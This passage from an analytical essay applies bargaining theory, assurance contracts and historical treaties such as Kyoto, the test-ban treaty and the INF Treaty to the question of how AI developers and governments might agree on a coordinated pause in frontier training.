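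In Nash's model, bargainers always reach a deal because each knows exactly what the other wants. Real negotiators may refuse a good offer because they expect a better one or doubt that the threatened default will happen.

### Showing that a commitment is real

In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997), the political scientist James Fearon distinguished two ways for leaders to show other states that they mean what they say. They can tie their hands by setting up a penalty that they will suffer only if they fail to follow through, usually punishment by their own public. Or they can sink costs by using up resources at the start, for example by mobilising troops. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal. They do better on average by tying their hands, although this creates a greater risk of war.

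A deposit that a developer loses if it trains during an agreed pause would give it a financial reason to keep the pause. Anthropic's delay to pretraining in autumn 2026 was closer to a sunk cost. Anthropic could not recover the money by keeping a later promise, so the delay gave it no new reason to keep one.

Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, argued that mobilising troops both costs money whether or not there is a war and makes victory more likely if there is one. In his model, leaders sometimes bluff. Similarly, if a developer bought a large stock of chips while offering to pause, the purchase might make its threat to race more believable but also increase the temptation to break its promise.

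Evidence is mixed on whether fear of public punishment commits leaders to carrying out their threats. *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War* estimates the effect from monthly records of disputes between states from 1993 to 2007, counting each pair of countries twice, once from each side. In 78% of these cases, the prospect of punishment at home committed a country to standing firm and pushed its opponent to back down. But in 81%, harsher punishment for backing down encouraged the country to start disputes. Historical case studies are less favourable to the theory. They found no case in which a public with dovish views punished a leader for failing to carry out a threat, and authoritarian governments threatened by democracies did not perceive the danger to democratic leaders in the way the theory predicts.

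This research is about threats of force, so it applies only loosely to promises of restraint. Still, if a US president tried to reassure China by risking the anger of American voters, Chinese leaders might not see much of a risk. Companies may not have much to fear from the public either. Anthropic, for example, dropped its promise to pause in February 2026 and was preparing to sell shares by June.

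### A consequence that hurts both sides

Suppose A and B would have to shut down all their large computing clusters, including those that serve customers, if they had no agreement by a certain date. Each values this outcome at 0. Even the version of B that values a race at 3.5 would now accept a mutual pause worth 3, because refusing would lead to the shutdown instead of a race. A default that is bad enough for everyone can therefore secure agreement from parties that would not pause in response to a reciprocal promise.

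B has an obvious reason to reject this default, since B would be giving up a race that it likes. It might accept if it were unsure who would win, or if it expected a good deal before the deadline. Otherwise someone more powerful, such as a government, would have to impose the default.

The other difficulty is that neither side wants the shutdown when the date arrives. If A and B ignore it and race, they get 2 each under the original payoffs instead of 0. As Schelling observed, a threat is meant to change the other side's behaviour, and once it has failed, the only reason left to carry it out is to honour the commitment. Both sides then want a way out. Because each can foresee this, neither takes the threat very seriously from the start.

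Schelling advised leaving "as little room as possible for judgment or discretion" in carrying out a threat. If the limits are vague, the parties will conclude that nobody has quite crossed them. He recommended tying threats to visible actions instead of intentions, even if the resulting lines are somewhat arbitrary. In an AI agreement, "no run above a stated number of FLOP after 1 March" would be better in this respect than "no reckless training", although it would allow some dangerous runs and prohibit some harmless ones.

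An automatic commitment removes the discretion altogether. Schelling compared commitments of this kind to the legal doctrine of the "last clear chance", which concerns who was the last person able to prevent an accident. If one driver visibly can no longer stop, the other has to get out of the way. Similarly, a time lock protects a bank because threatening a clerk who cannot open the vault is useless. If the licences for A's and B's clusters expired automatically, B would gain nothing by waiting for A to back down.

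How much this helps depends on who can cancel the commitment. In the house sale, the seller could offer the third party a small sum to release the buyer from his bet. Schelling warned that many contractual commitments have this weakness, because the same bargain still has to be made, only with more people. Two governments that write an automatic clause can usually agree to delete it. The clause will hold against one government that wants to escape alone, but if the consequence hurts both, they are likely to want to cancel it. The US budget sequester carried the same risk, since Congress could repeal the automatic cuts it had enacted.

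An automatic clause for AI would be more credible if cancelling it required the consent of someone with no reason to give it. A slow cancellation procedure would also help. Schelling's example is a US negotiating position fixed by law when Congress clearly will not meet again in time to change it.

A consequence that grows gradually may also be easier to believe. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) distinguished threats meant to prevent an action from threats meant to stop one already under way. Asking a rival to halt training usually requires the second kind, which is harder to make because the rival carries on if neither side does anything. People who make such threats therefore often start the punishment at once and continue it until the other side complies. In his earlier essay, Schelling observed that a landlord can remove tenants more easily by shutting off the utilities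 than by threatening to evict them.

The default in an AI negotiation could escalate in steps, for example by reducing each side's permitted training compute by 5% for every month without a deal. The first cut would be small enough to carry out, and carrying it out would make the next one more believable. Gradual cuts would also give the parties several chances to settle before the damage became severe.

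### Mistakes and misjudgement

If a threat always succeeded, the severity of the threatened consequence would not matter, because it would never happen. Schelling's book gives several reasons why a threat might fail. The person making the threat might misjudge what the target wants or fail to communicate the threat clearly. The target might already have committed itself to the forbidden action or lost the ability to comply.

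He used a simple model to show why this favours milder threats. If the target complies, the threatener gets 1 and the target gets 0. If the target defies the threat and nothing happens, the threatener gets 0 and the target gets 1. If the consequence takes effect, the target loses *X* and the threatener loses *Y*. The threatener can commit to any probability *π* of imposing the consequence if the target defies the threat.

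The target's expected payoff from defiance is then (1 − *π*) − *πX*, so the threat can work only if *π* is greater than 1/(1 + *X*). If *X* is 4, a probability just above 20% is enough. Let *P* be the chance that the threat fails for one of the reasons above. The threatener's expected payoff is (1 − *P*) − *PπY*. If *P* is 10% and *Y* is 10, making the consequence certain gives the threatener an expected payoff of −0.1, which is worse than making no threat. With a probability just above 20%, the expected payoff is about 0.7.

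Few governments would sign an agreement that decided at random whether to halt their AI industry. But Schelling showed that in this model, reducing the size of the consequence has the same effect as reducing its probability, so a smaller consequence can replace a random one. The default should be just severe enough to make agreement attractive, because any extra severity adds to the loss if something goes wrong.

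A consequence can also take effect when the target has complied, for example because a meter misreads a training run or an inspector mistakes ordinary customer use for training. Schelling assumed that the risk of such accidents is proportional to *π*, just as a guard dog that is more ready to bite burglars is also more likely to bite passers-by. If the accident risk is 10% when the consequence is certain, and *Y* is again 10, the certain threat is again worth −0.1. When *π* is 20%, the threat is worth 0.78.

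Sometimes both sides commit themselves by mistake. Schelling imagined two people bargaining by letter, each of whom posts a binding final offer before receiving the other's. He thought governments could make a similar mistake because decisions in a crisis depend on incomplete evidence, on who happens to be present and on officials acting with delegated authority. An automatic clause avoids some of this confusion, but it also removes the person who might have noticed a false alarm.

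Schelling was mostly writing about nuclear war, and a mistaken pause in AI training would be far less serious. The developers might lose several weeks and a good deal of money before resuming. A mistake is more dangerous when it leads everyone to drop their limits. If a false report of cheating released both sides from their limits, each might have made progress it was unwilling to give up by the time they discovered the error. The parties can therefore accept a more automatic trigger for a short pause than for a release from their limits.

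### Deadlines in the laboratory

Alvin Roth, Keith Murnighan and Françoise Schoumaker published influential experiments on bargaining deadlines in 1988. Pairs of people had a fixed time to agree on how to divide a prize, and many settled just before time ran out. This pattern was more consistent across versions of the game than other features of the results, such as the terms of the agreements. It also appears in court cases. In one sample, the parties settled 70% of cases in the last 30 days before trial, including 13% on the day of the trial.

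If waiting carries no penalty, negotiators have a good reason to wait, because whoever makes the last offer before the deadline can give the other side a final choice between that offer and nothing. The official in Romer and Rosenthal's model does this.

A later experiment at Bilkent University in Turkey tested the effect of a shorter deadline. Working in pairs, 360 students played heads of department who had to divide a salary budget, and a pair that failed to agree earned nothing from the bargaining. The student who had done better in a quiz could point to an earlier division that gave the better performer two-thirds, while the other could ask for an equal split. Both could make offers and send messages at any time.

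| Time allowed | Pairs that failed to agree | Agreements reached in the last five seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 4 of 89 (4.5%) | 26 of 85 (31%) |
| 90 seconds | 22 of 70 (31%) | 24 of 48 (50%) |

Almost a third of the pairs with 90 seconds failed to reach a deal, as did 38% of those with only 45 seconds, even though any compromise would have left both students better off than no deal. The pairs with 90 seconds had time to bargain, and made about five offers on average. The terms of the agreements also hardly changed, with the better performer receiving an average of 59% with ten minutes and 60% with 90 seconds. A default that hurts both sides evidently does not guarantee a deal, especially if they disagree about what is fair.

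Other experiments have had mixed results. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other accepts or rejects the offer, with rejection leaving both with nothing. In one experiment, players rejected about 60% of offers under time pressure, compared with 20% without it, but the difference disappeared when they played repeatedly. Most of the experiments in a 1998 review, however, found that time pressure led people to concede and cooperate more. In another experiment, giving players more attempts to agree made them less likely to reach agreement, because they conceded less.

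These results are easier to reconcile if a deadline can be either too short or too long. *Optimal deadlines for agreements* (Damiano, Li and Suen, 2011) develops a theory of this kind. Although delay harms the parties, it can help a negotiation by making them more forthcoming with information. A deadline may lead them to stall, which means they stop conceding until near the end, or to deadlock, which means they stop for good. An extension hurts the parties if they are stalling but helps if they are deadlocked. When their initial conflict is moderate, the best deadline is finite but not immediate. However, a negotiator who sees the other side refusing to move may not know whether it is stalling or deadlocked.

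*Deadline Effects in Sequential Bargaining* (2005) tested whether people still wait until the end to agree when they bargain over several periods. They agreed earlier if the prize shrank over time, and also if they took turns in the different roles. The first result gives some support to defaults that become harsher each month, since a single penalty on the final day gives the parties little reason to settle early.

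It is hard to know how far this applies to states. The students at Bilkent earned about 40 lira on average, roughly the price of a week's lunches in the canteen, and bargained only once. Governments have to satisfy rival factions at home and will deal with each other again, which gives them reasons both to stand firm and to protect their reputation for keeping agreements. They can also postpone a deadline, which the students could not do.

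The students also knew exactly what they would get if they failed to agree, but two governments might each expect to win an AI race and so overestimate what they would get without a deal. The experimenters paid every student according to the agreement, so nobody had a chance to break one. The experiment therefore left out the main obstacle to a deal in the two-developer example, which is the temptation to race once the other has paused.

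## When does “I will if enough others will” bring everyone in?

Two developers can each simply pledge, "I'll pause if you do." When there are more, each has to decide how many others are enough, and their answers may differ. Suppose there are five developers. A and B will each pause only if at least three developers pause, including themselves. C needs at least four, and D and E need all five.

If they all wait to see who stops, nobody does, because even A and B won't pause until two others have. If instead each gives a signed conditional pledge to a trusted intermediary on the same day, the intermediary can look for the largest group that could pause without violating any member's condition. That group is all five, since five pausing meets everyone's condition, and nobody has to go first.

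If E refuses outright, the total can't exceed four, so D drops out. That leaves three, which is too few for C. Without C, only A and B are left, so they drop out too and nobody pauses. Any of the other four could have caused the same collapse by refusing, because D and E will pause only if all five do.

If D had lowered its condition slightly and agreed to pause with three others, four developers would have paused despite E's refusal, instead of none. Someone organising a pause might therefore achieve more by persuading D to do this than by pleading with E.

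### Contracts that bind nobody until enough have signed

Economists call this kind of arrangement an assurance contract. *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts* (Tabarrok, 1998) explains it with the example of a town that has to build a dike before a flood. A dike six feet high will hold back the river, and anything lower is useless. A resident gets 900 if everyone helps, including her, and 950 if the others build the dike without her. If she works and they don't, she loses 100. She does better by staying at home in either case, and she may do so because she fears wasting her effort or because she hopes to benefit from everyone else's.

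The mayor can remove the first reason by announcing that work will start only if enough people come to the town hall. Nobody can then lose 100, but a resident can still get 950 by letting the others do the work. If the mayor instead announces that work will start only if everyone comes, a resident who stays at home gets no dike, so helping is her best choice as long as she expects all the others to help.

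But she may not expect that. If even one neighbour is likely to stay at home, she gains nothing by going to the town hall, and she loses a little if the walk is a nuisance. Her neighbours can reason the same way about her. For a town of 25 people, Tabarrok counts more than 33 million equilibria, and the town builds the dike in only one of them. An equilibrium here is a combination of choices in which nobody would gain by changing only their own.

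Bagnoli and Lipman (1989), in *Provision of Public Goods*, were more optimistic. In their model, neighbours offer money for a streetlight, and a collector returns it all if the total is less than the cost. Suppose the light costs 1 and each of two neighbours values it at 0.6. If both offer nothing, either would have to pay the full 1 to get the light, which is more than it is worth to her. But each can work out that the other has no good reason to offer more than 0.6, so an offer below 0.4 has no chance of succeeding. A higher offer might succeed, and is refunded if it fails. Bagnoli and Lipman proved that if people rule out pointless offers in this way, they will pay for the light whenever it is worth more to them in total than it costs.

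Bagnoli and Lipman's proof assumes the neighbours know how much the light is worth to each other. Without that knowledge, people may offer less and hope the rest will cover the difference, and Bagnoli and Lipman acknowledged that the group could then fail to buy a light that everyone wants. This is a serious limitation because AI developers have a strong incentive to exaggerate what a pause would cost them.

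The streetlight is also all or nothing, whereas a pause can be longer or shorter. Bagnoli and Lipman showed why this matters by adding a second light. Two neighbours each value the first light at 1 and the second at 0.7, and the lights cost 1 and 1.3. Both are worth buying, but one neighbour must pay at least 1 of the total 2.3. If she withdraws 1, the remaining 1.3 still covers the first light, so she loses only the second and comes out 0.3 ahead. Bagnoli and Lipman's solution is to collect for one light at a time and stop as soon as a round falls short. Short renewable pauses would help here too, provided each one started only if every developer committed to its full length. If each developer could choose its own length, it would be tempted to trim a few weeks and rely on the others.

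Tabarrok's solution is to pay people for signing a contract that fails. An organiser sets a required number of signatures, *K*. If fewer than *K* people sign, the organiser pays each signatory an amount *F*. If at least *K* sign, each signatory pays *S* and the organiser provides something worth *V* to everyone. Suppose *K* is the whole group and *S* is less than *V*. If everyone else signs, a person gets *V* − *S* by signing and nothing by refusing. If someone else refuses, signing earns *F* and refusing earns nothing. Signing is therefore the better choice whatever the others do, which is why Tabarrok calls the contract "dominant". *F* can be very small, and the organiser never has to pay it because everyone signs. Tabarrok compares this to a guarantee on bank deposits, which can prevent a run and so never cost anything.

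A government or a foundation could make such an offer to AI developers, promising to pay each signatory if too few others signed. This might help if most developers wanted a joint pause but saw no point in being among the few to sign. It would not persuade a developer that expected to win the race. In Tabarrok's model, if the good is worth less to people than what they must pay if the contract succeeds, the contract ends up exactly one signature short and everyone who signed collects the fee. An organiser who overestimated developers' interest in a pause could therefore end up paying the signatories without getting a pause.

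Success is also less certain because people's private valuations differ. In one of Tabarrok's examples, these valuations are spread evenly between zero and a maximum. A profit-seeking organiser of a large group then sets the threshold at about half its members, and the contract succeeds only half the time.

### High thresholds and vetoes

A requirement that everyone sign stops free riding, but it also gives everyone a veto. To see what happens without it, suppose that five parties have 10 points each. Each party that contributes its 10 points gives 6 points to every party, including itself. If all five contribute, each gets 30 points, and if none does, each keeps 10.

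Two parties can sustain an agreement without outside enforcement. Each gets 12 points, but would get only 10 if it left and the other then left too. Another party has little reason to join them. It would get 18 points as a member but 22 as an outsider, because it would keep its own 10 and get 12 from the other two. The agreement therefore stops at two members, who each get less than any of the three outsiders.

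Now suppose the agreement lapses unless all five contribute. A party that leaves would then get 10 points instead of 30, so no party should want to leave as long as the others would let the agreement lapse. But the remaining four would get 24 each by carrying on and only 10 each by letting it lapse, so they will be tempted to rewrite it. A party that foresees this can leave and collect 34.

Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, studied this problem in treaties that no third party can enforce. One of his two models allows only punishments that countries would not prefer to renegotiate when the time came to carry them out. In both, he found that when many countries share a resource, an agreement achieves little more than they would without one. The prospects for a pause in frontier training are better if only a handful of developers and two or three governments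 have to agree, but each of them is then more likely to be indispensable.

Most international environmental agreements have a minimum participation rule, so they take effect only once enough states have joined. *Reaching for the Threshold* (2025) explains these rules as a response to states being unsure whether others will cooperate. A low threshold gets an agreement started but lets the remaining states benefit without joining. Raising it protects early members from exploitation but allows a few holdouts to block the whole agreement. For an AI pause, the choice of threshold depends on how much damage one outsider could do. If a single developer training in secret could get far ahead, a low threshold might start a pause that its members soon abandon.

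### Conditional promises in the laboratory

*Conditional vs. Voluntary Contribution Mechanism* (Reischmann, 2015) tested whether conditional promises increase cooperation. At Heidelberg University, 195 people, mostly students, played in fixed groups of five for 20 rounds, with the same payoffs as in the example above. In the voluntary version, players chose whether to contribute their 10 points. In the conditional version, each player stated how many of the other four had to contribute before they would. A computer then found the largest set of players whose conditions were all met and collected their points automatically.

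In some groups, every player benefited from the contributions and knew that the others did too. In the rest, each player had a 20% chance of not benefiting and knew only their own outcome. The table gives contribution rates in the last ten rounds, only for players who benefited.

| Treatment | Groups of five | Average contribution rate |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone benefits, conditional | 8 | 93% |
| Everyone benefits, voluntary | 7 | 60% |
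| Some may not benefit, conditional | 12 | 81% |
| Some may not benefit, voluntary | 12 | 53% |

The two versions produced similar contributions at first. Voluntary giving then declined, as it usually does in such experiments, while conditional giving did not. One reason may be that a conditional offer carries almost no risk. If three players are already contributing, either of the other two can offer to contribute if all four others do. Nothing changes until the last player makes the same offer, and then everyone gets 30 points. Reischmann and Oechssler (2018), in *The Binary Conditional Contribution Mechanism for public good provision in dynamic settings*, proved that if players improve their choices over time using only safe offers like this one, every stable outcome is efficient, meaning that nobody can do better without someone else doing worse. The stable outcomes in the experiment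 were all efficient. But only about half the messages in the 2015 analysis were safe improvements, so the theory predicted the groups' final outcomes more accurately than the steps they took to reach them.

Conditional cooperation also broke down more abruptly. Near the end of the game, some players in the groups with private information tried to keep their points while the others contributed. This violated the others' conditions, and contributions collapsed completely, a larger final drop than under voluntary giving. The sensitivity to others' choices that discourages people from leaving also means that one mistake can cause a general breakdown, as E's refusal did in the five-developer example.

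Promises were harder to match when players could contribute any whole number of points. In a follow-up at Heidelberg, 22 groups of five played for 40 rounds with 20 points each per round. Under the two conditional versions, offers failed to fit together in about a quarter of rounds, so nobody contributed anything in those rounds. Overall, contributions were not significantly higher than under voluntary giving. Oechssler, Reischmann and Sofianos (2019), in *The conditional contribution mechanism for repeated public goods*, got better results from a version in which each player sent two offers to contribute a stated amount if the total reached a stated level. Almost 80% of outcomes were efficient when players had full information, and contributions were significantly higher than under voluntary giving. The contrast with the follow-up suggests developers would find it easier to coordinate on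 one standard pause than on pauses of many lengths and kinds.

An efficient outcome in the first experiment could include a free rider. When four players contributed, the fifth had 34 points and would have dropped to 30 by joining, so no change could help one player without hurting another. A pause in frontier training might fail with only four of five developers, because the fifth could keep advancing and might make the others give up. The computer also enforced each promise once its conditions were met. A real intermediary could announce that all five developers had to pause, but would need another way to make them comply.

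*Provision of Public Goods via Unilateral but Mutually Conditional Commitments* (2025) extends the theory to parties that can contribute different amounts or different things. Each party submits a rule stating how much it will do for every level of action by the others, and the largest set of actions consistent with all the rules becomes binding. Good and bad equilibria both exist, as in Tabarrok's town, but the bad ones disappear if groups of parties can change their rules together. In a simulation of three countries cutting emissions and revising their rules one at a time, nearly all of 100 runs came close to an efficient agreement within 30 years. Thirty years may be tolerable for climate policy but is far too slow for AI, so developers would have to settle on compatible conditions by talking to each other.

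The paper also applies this idea to the 1978 Group of Seven summit in Bonn, where leaders agreed on a complicated package of economic concessions. It shows that a chain of conditional promises could have produced the same package. For example, the United States would reduce oil imports if France accepted tariff cuts, France would accept them if Germany stimulated its economy, Germany would do that if Britain cut tariffs, and so on through Japan and Canada back to the United States. Similarly, a country that cares little about an AI pause could in principle join an agreement in return for something else it wants.

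### Three conditions in climate and nuclear policy

The Kyoto Protocol, a 1997 treaty limiting the greenhouse gas emissions of industrialised countries, had two thresholds for taking effect. At least 55 countries had to ratify it, and they had to include industrialised countries that together produced at least 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. Enough countries had ratified by May 2002, but the emissions threshold was harder to reach. The United States had produced about 36% of the total, and the Bush administration had rejected the treaty in 2001. Without the United States, the others could reach 55% only if Russia, which had produced about 17%, joined.

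Russia made good use of this position. Later in 2001 it won a larger allowance for carbon absorbed by its forests. In May 2004 the European Union agreed to terms for Russia's entry into the World Trade Organization, and President Putin promised to speed up ratification. Russia ratified the treaty that autumn, and it entered into force in February 2005.

Because Kyoto's thresholds named no country, the treaty could survive the refusal of the largest emitter. But that refusal left little room for others to stay out. The same could happen with a pause agreement that took effect only when developers with a combined share of at least 70% of frontier computing power had signed. If five developers had 30%, 25%, 20%, 15% and 10%, any one of them could refuse without preventing the pause. But if the largest refused, the other four would all have to sign, so each would have a veto, including the one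 with only 10%.

Kyoto met its thresholds for entry into force, but that did not make it a success. Barrett (2008) argued in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* that its limits were too generous and that a new climate treaty would have to enforce both participation and compliance. Canada announced its withdrawal in 2011, and the treaty stayed in force without it. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty does not normally end merely because its membership falls below the number needed to start it. Developers that agree to pause only because enough others are pausing would therefore need a clause that keeps the threshold in effect throughout the pause.

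The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 sets a stricter condition. It lists 44 states that had nuclear power or research reactors and took part in the negotiations, and it cannot enter into force until all 44 ratify. Several governments did not want to give up testing while India, Pakistan and Israel remained free to test, so they insisted on including all three. India, which had already said it would not sign, objected to the requirement.

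The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has never entered into force, although more than 170 states have ratified it. It requires ratification by 44 listed states, and nine of them have been missing since Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. The others are the United States, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea, Israel, Iran and Egypt. Each can cite the others' absence as a reason not to ratify. The signatories still built a worldwide network for detecting nuclear explosions, and most nuclear powers have observed voluntary test moratoria. But a negotiator who wants a binding AI pause should be wary of requiring every developer or country whose participation seems important to join before the pause takes effect. That requirement may protect those who sign from being left behind, but it also lets any listed party prevent the pause from binding anyone by refusing to join.

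The European Union used a condition to offer larger emissions cuts rather than to delay a treaty. In March 2007 its leaders committed to cutting emissions to 20% below the 1990 level by 2020, whatever other countries did. They offered to raise this to 30% if other developed countries made comparable cuts and the more advanced developing countries contributed adequately.

The EU never moved to the 30% target. It had not defined "comparable" or "adequately" in numbers, so other governments couldn't know what would be enough, and the EU was the judge of whether they had done it. They also had little to gain, because the extra cut amounted to roughly half a billion tonnes a year, or about 1% of world emissions, and they would get the first 20% whatever they did. The EU's emissions in 2020 were roughly 30% below the 1990 level anyway, partly because of the pandemic.

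An unconditional first step achieves something even if every rival refuses to follow, but it leaves the developer with less to bargain with. Anthropic's June 2026 statement offered no unconditional pause, which left the company more to bargain with but did not ensure any pause if rivals refused.

### A pledge for researchers

Individual researchers, as well as companies and governments, could sign conditional pledges. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, a proposal posted online in May 2026, outlines one possible version. A researcher would promise to stop working on AI capabilities for at least *K* months if at least *N* employees at each frontier lab signed the same statement. The author suggests including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta AI, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek, but does not specify *K* or *N*.

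Researchers could keep the promise by taking leave, walking out, or coming to work but doing only safety research. The author took inspiration from biologists who agreed to stop working towards mirror life because they could not rule out a catastrophe. Mirror life means organisms built from mirror-image versions of the usual biological molecules.

Under the plan, organisers would first survey lab employees about whether they would sign any version of the pledge, and what would stop them. If there was enough interest, the organisers would build a secure website where researchers signed with their real names and proved where they worked. The site would keep the names confidential unless the condition was met. Until then, it would publish the number of signatures at each lab without identifying the lab, for example "Org. A: 27".

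The running totals would work partly like an assurance contract, since researchers could see that others were willing and prepare for a stoppage if the numbers came close. The author thinks the totals would be valuable even if the stoppage never happened, because a researcher who offers to give up months of work shows more concern than one who signs an open letter. This is fair, since the open letters of 2026 committed none of their signatories to stop. The author adds that if few researchers signed, the government would have evidence that the industry could not regulate itself. That inference is weaker, because officials could just as easily conclude that most researchers weren't worried. Adding a survey question about why people refused could help settle this.

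Researchers might have practical reasons not to walk out. Those who did so against their employer's wishes could lose their income and career. Many researchers at American companies are foreign citizens, and those on H-1B work visas would have 60 days to find a new sponsor if they lost their jobs. Researchers in China could face government scrutiny and penalties beyond dismissal. The author asks whether an agreement without the Chinese labs would be worthwhile, but American researchers might refuse to sign it.

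Signing is risky even if the pledge never takes effect. The website would have to confirm that each person worked at a lab without alerting the lab, and the author doubts that any way of checking a work email address is completely safe. This risk is like the walk to the town hall in Tabarrok's example, but with much more at stake. A researcher who expects the pledge to fail has a good reason not to risk exposure, and if enough people think this way, it will fail. A fund for legal costs, lost income and new visa sponsors would reduce the risk. Paying people who signed a pledge that failed, as in Tabarrok's contract, would be harder to justify because it would attract people who had no intention of stopping.

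The threshold is another weakness, because requiring *N* signatures at every lab gives each of seven workforces a veto, much like the list in the test-ban treaty. If people at one lab were afraid to sign, the stoppage would fail however willing the other six were. The alternative is to let each researcher choose a condition, as players did in Heidelberg, and have the website look for the largest group whose members' conditions are all met. Some might stop if 200 colleagues at three labs did, while others would insist on all seven. This would allow a smaller stoppage to begin, but the scheme would be harder to explain and the labs left out could gain ground. A commenter on the proposal estimated that the less trustworthy labs were only two to five months behind the leader, so a year-long pause would need at least some of them.

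Even a successful pledge would depend on people keeping their word. Once the website published the names, signers who stayed at work would risk embarrassment, but not a lawsuit or a fine. A walkout would also have less effect if labs needed their researchers less, and the same commenter suggested that progress might come to depend more on computing power than on people. The author replied that labs were generally thought to still need their researchers, but agreed that time might be running out for a walkout to make a major difference.

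## Have deadlines with automatic consequences produced agreements?

In December 1979, NATO offered the Soviet Union talks on medium-range nuclear missiles and said it would station new American missiles in Western Europe from 1983 unless the talks removed the need. In August 2011, the US Congress gave a committee of its own members until November to agree on budget savings, with automatic cuts to follow if they failed. Both deadlines passed without an agreement, and both consequences took effect. NATO got a missile treaty four years after the first missiles arrived. Most accounts treat NATO's decision as a success and the budget law as a failure.

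### NATO's two tracks

NATO was worried about the Soviet SS-20, a mobile, accurate missile that carried several warheads. It could reach Western Europe but not the American mainland. NATO had no comparable land-based missile, so a US president might have had to answer an SS-20 attack with intercontinental weapons, risking a Soviet strike on American cities. The West German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, complained in 1977 that the superpowers had overlooked missiles of this range in their arms talks.

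On 12 December 1979, NATO (1979) announced that the United States would deploy 108 Pershing II ballistic missile launchers and 464 ground-launched cruise missiles, 572 in all, each with one warhead. At the same time, the United States would try to negotiate equal, verifiable limits on such missiles. Ministers promised to examine NATO's needs "in the light of concrete results" from the talks, but they left NATO to judge what result would be enough. The deployment was also not fully automatic, because governments still had to get it through reluctant parliaments.

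On 18 November 1981, Ronald Reagan offered to cancel the whole deployment if the Soviet Union dismantled its SS-20s and its older SS-4s and SS-5s. Under this offer, known as the zero option, the Soviets would have scrapped missiles they already had, while the United States would have given up missiles it had not yet deployed. Savranskaya and Blanton suggest in *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF* that the American officials who drafted the offer expected a refusal and wanted a strong negotiating position and a propaganda advantage. Reagan probably meant it, since historians increasingly see him as a consistent opponent of nuclear weapons.

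The talks in Geneva made little progress, partly because the Soviets wanted British and French weapons to count towards the Western total. When the first American missiles arrived in late 1983, the Soviet delegation walked out. The two governments agreed in January 1985 to start new talks, which opened that March, just as Mikhail Gorbachev became Soviet leader.

Agreement then came in stages. In January 1986 Gorbachev proposed abolishing all nuclear weapons, starting with medium-range missiles in Europe and half of each superpower's strategic arsenal. At the Reykjavik summit in October he stopped asking for British and French weapons to be counted and in effect accepted the zero option, but only as part of a package that also limited Reagan's planned space-based missile defence. He dropped that condition in February 1987. In April he agreed to include shorter-range missiles as well, and he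 and Reagan signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty on 8 December.

The treaty banned American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846 (National Security Archive, 2019). These made up only 3 or 4% of the world's nuclear weapons, but inspectors could check their destruction far more closely than earlier treaties had allowed. The treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew and accused Russia of violating it.

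### Did the missiles bring the treaty?

The European Leadership Network's *The Demise of the INF Treaty* (2019) gives the usual reading, that deployment combined with dialogue produced the treaty. The Soviets rejected the zero option in 1981, when the United States could offer only a promise not to deploy its own missiles, and accepted it once there were American missiles to remove.

Soviet leaders were afraid of the Pershing II. *The INF Treaty of 1987* (Gassert, Geiger and Wentker, 2021) estimates that the missile could hit targets in the Soviet Union in less than 15 minutes, and the Soviets had no defence against it. Gorbachev wrote in his memoirs that the treaty had removed "a pistol held to our head". He had used almost the same image in October 1986, at a private meeting to prepare for Reykjavik. The earlier remark is better evidence, because politicians' memoirs often make their concessions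 look wise, and in 1986 he had no treaty to defend.

The timing is harder to explain. Four years of threatened deployment produced no deal, and the deployment itself ended the talks for more than a year. Anatoly Dobrynin, the longtime Soviet ambassador in Washington, thought Reagan's belligerence had "backfired" and made the Soviets dig in for a long confrontation. Yuri Andropov and Konstantin Chernenko, who led the Soviet Union between the walkout and Gorbachev's rise, faced the same missiles but did not reach a deal.

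Gorbachev's rise explains this better. He made concessions that his military disliked, above all by including the Oka, a new missile that the Soviets had tested only to 400 kilometres, below the treaty's lower limit. According to Savranskaya and Blanton, he and his foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, kept the chief of the General Staff out of the discussion in which they agreed to give up the missile. The defence minister called the decision a "state crime". Gorbachev replaced him in May 1987, after a West German amateur pilot got past the air defences and landed a small plane in central Moscow. The Soviet Union eventually destroyed 239 Okas. A more cautious leader could have refused to include the Oka and still kept the option of a treaty.

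The military case for removing nuclear weapons from Europe predated Gorbachev. General Staff studies in 1968 and 1972 had found that Soviet and allied troops could not advance even 50 kilometres a day across a nuclear battlefield, although their plans assumed 150, and that most of the soldiers would die of radiation poisoning. By the mid-1970s Soviet planners understood that a nuclear war would cancel out their advantage in conventional forces. NATO's decision therefore cannot have started this thinking. Gassert and colleagues argue that the decision made it harder for the military reformers to act on this thinking because it worsened relations with the West.

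Economic strain also mattered, but it explains Gorbachev's wider aims better than it explains the treaty. He believed the arms race was ruining the Soviet economy. Anatoly Chernyaev, who became one of his closest advisers, wrote in his diary in January 1986 that the country had to free itself from this burden to revive. But a treaty covering a few per cent of nuclear weapons could not save much money, and the Oka was expensive to destroy. The economic motive better explains why Gorbachev most wanted an agreement to halve strategic arsenals, which he did not get while Reagan was in office.

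Protesters in Western Europe failed to stop the deployment. Their strength before 1983 may even have given the Soviets a reason to wait, hoping that NATO governments would give in. Public opinion had more influence later. Margaret Thatcher and the West German chancellor, Helmut Kohl, had both won approval for the missiles at home and were uneasy about removing them, but voters and the US government welcomed the prospect of a treaty. Thatcher accepted the removal in May 1987, shortly before an election.

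Opinion in Europe also influenced Moscow. On 25 February 1987 Alexander Yakovlev, another of Gorbachev's advisers, sent him a memorandum urging him to negotiate on medium-range missiles separately. The Politburo agreed the next day, and Gorbachev's arguments at the meeting closely followed the memorandum. Yakovlev feared that the Soviet Union's return to nuclear testing that week would damage its image in Europe, and thought a bold offer would offset this. But his main argument was that Gorbachev had to move soon if he wanted any arms agreement with Reagan. The Iran-Contra scandal, in which Reagan's staff had secretly sold arms to Iran and sent the proceeds to rebels in Nicaragua, had weakened him, and he had less than two years left in office.

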